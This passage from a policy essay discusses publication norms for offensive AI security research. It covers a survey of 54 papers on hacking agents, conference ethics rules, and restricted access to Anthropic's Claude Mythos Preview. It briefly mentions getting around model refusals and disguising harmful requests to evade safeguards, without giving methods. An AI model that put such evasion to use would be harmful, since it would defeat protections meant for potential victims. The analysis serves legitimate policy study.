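The sample is small, so some of the comparisons are uncertain. Seven of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use had a concrete countermeasure, compared with one of the other 23. If acknowledgement made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If the 54 papers were a random sample from a larger literature, the true share with a concrete countermeasure could plausibly be between about 8% and 27%. They weren't, so papers that the search missed could also change the results.

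The survey also measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. Some may have warned a company privately or withheld their code without giving a reason. Even counting every unreleased agent as a deliberate precaution, and including general advice, Happe and Cito get only 38 papers with some countermeasure. The survey contains no evidence that anybody used these agents in a crime.

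### New rules for security papers

Six leading security conferences now have ethics requirements, and all of them reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify the people their work affects, weigh benefits against harms, explain why they decided to go ahead, describe how they reduced the risks, and list any risks they haven't reduced. Two of the others, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS, give only a sentence or two of guidance.

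Most of the 54 papers came before these rules, so they are a baseline for judging future papers rather than evidence that the rules have failed. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and the IEEE S&P conference now require. That share should rise quickly, because adding a section is easy. Happe and Cito doubt that much else will change, since authors can meet most of the requirements by documenting who might be harmed. Under USENIX's rule, a team could still release a working agent if it listed the unresolved dangers.

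One proposed checklist focuses more closely on what an attacker could use. Under it, authors should tell AI companies how they got around a model's refusals, give defenders specific advice, and consider how better language models would change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models could increase abuse.

Proposals such as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* give developers of open-weight models similar advice about reassessing releases as circumstances change. These proposals at least call for evidence about the system, which a developer can't supply by adding a sentence to a README. But they are too recent to have much of a track record, and a developer that isn't seeking publication loses little by ignoring them.

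### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the leading recent example of structured access, in which the developer hosts the model and chooses its users. Anthropic restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported that about 50 partners had access in early April and had since made more than 10,000 findings. TechSpot (2026), in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, put the number of organisations at about 150, presumably including some that joined later.

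The partners had time to look for weaknesses before attackers could use a comparable model. The 10,000 findings suggest that they used this time, but a finding doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes the software and users install the fix. The total therefore doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented.

Outsiders also found it hard to judge how dangerous the model was. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. This supports Anthropic's caution about attacks more than its claims about the model's value to defenders, though the partners' results suggest that it was useful to them too.

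A seven-month lead also means that delay could gain only limited time, because other models would have caught up within the year if the trend had continued. The sensible use of such a delay is to repair as much software as possible, starting with programs that many people depend on.

About two months after the restricted preview of Mythos, Anthropic made a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, generally available on 9 June, while keeping Mythos itself restricted. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Fable 5 came with safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, one of them sent certain requests to a weaker model.

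Anthropic staged its release differently from OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI gave the public successively larger models until anyone could have the full weights. Anthropic gave the public a strong model but kept the weights and limited what people could do with it. An attacker can't get past such a safeguard by deleting a file, but a determined one may find a way to disguise a harmful request. The weaker model may also answer an honest security tester whose request looks suspicious.

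It is hard to tell how much a publication norm contributed to Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. GPT-2 had made it normal for a company to hold back a model on safety grounds, but Anthropic already sold hosted access to its models and kept their weights private. Restricting Mythos delayed some sales, whereas publishing its weights would have let others run the model without paying Anthropic. Anthropic therefore gives up much less by using structured access than would a university group whose reputation depends on other people using its models, or a company such as Z.ai that publishes weights.

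### Gatekeepers and the people outside the gate

The organisation that restricts a model also decides who may check its claims. University researchers who find an embarrassing flaw may worry about losing future access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board would still control access, but it would not be selling the model, so auditors would have less reason to fear the developer. It could also choose auditors whom the developer would not have thought of inviting.

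Companies can also use safety as an excuse for secrecy. The Partnership acknowledged that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding code to prevent harm or to protect valuable technology. Often both motives will be present. An outside review of the evidence, like Epoch AI's, helps more than guessing which motive matters most. A conference could go further by letting a few independent researchers test restricted material privately and asking authors to limit any claim that nobody else can check.

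Access also tends to go to organisations that are already well connected. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a small number of Indian organisations, whose names weren't public, had joined Project Glasswing. A local hospital or small software company in India faces many of the same attackers as a bank in New York but is less likely to be invited. The programme can still protect them indirectly if a partner fixes software they use.

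Governments can also change who has access to a hosted model. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported on 19 June that a US export order had shut down other versions of Mythos. Some early testers, including the security companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. An agency that plans its defences around another country's hosted model can lose it suddenly, whereas it could keep using weights it had downloaded.

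Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes later efforts to widen access. Wider access may reduce the inequality, but each additional user needs vetting. Stricter vetting will exclude more small organisations with few credentials, but relaxing it will admit more impostors. Happe and Cito favour screening requests for malicious content, and recognise that somebody then has to decide who counts as a legitimate security researcher.

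Withholding weights causes a separate problem for poorer universities. A wealthy laboratory that disagrees with a developer's decision can train its own model. The Brown students had $50,000 worth of computing from Google, more than many researchers could have found. Those researchers depend on published weights for work that a hosted service doesn't allow, such as examining a model's internal activity. Cheap or free accounts would only help them run ordinary tests.

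The Partnership also worried that researchers would follow norms only on paper. Authors might resent a slow or arbitrary review and treat it as a form to complete. A completed form could also make everyone too confident that someone had considered the danger. A detailed list of possible misuses could sometimes give criminals ideas, so the Partnership suggested showing reviewers the full list and removing parts of it before publication.

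### Before the release and after it

Publication norms apply before release, while the author can still choose what to publish. The Harbour group could have trained the agent not to bluff, published only the paper, or run Harbour on its own machines for approved researchers. Once the files are on GitHub, the car dealer can ignore any warnings the group adds, and the nephew can delete them.

Publication norms also apply to people who are easier to influence than those a disclaimer is meant for. Members of a university group have reputations, colleagues and future papers to think about. Leahy gave up a planned release after a few conversations, although no law or contract required it. A disclaimer is meant for strangers, many of whom have never heard of the author and will never submit a paper to the same conference.

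Conferences have less influence over developers outside the research community. They have little influence over a company that releases a model to attract customers, and almost none over an anonymous programmer.

A research-only disclaimer is also easier to defy than a decision to withhold a model, because the files are already available to download. People who disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had to rebuild the model themselves.
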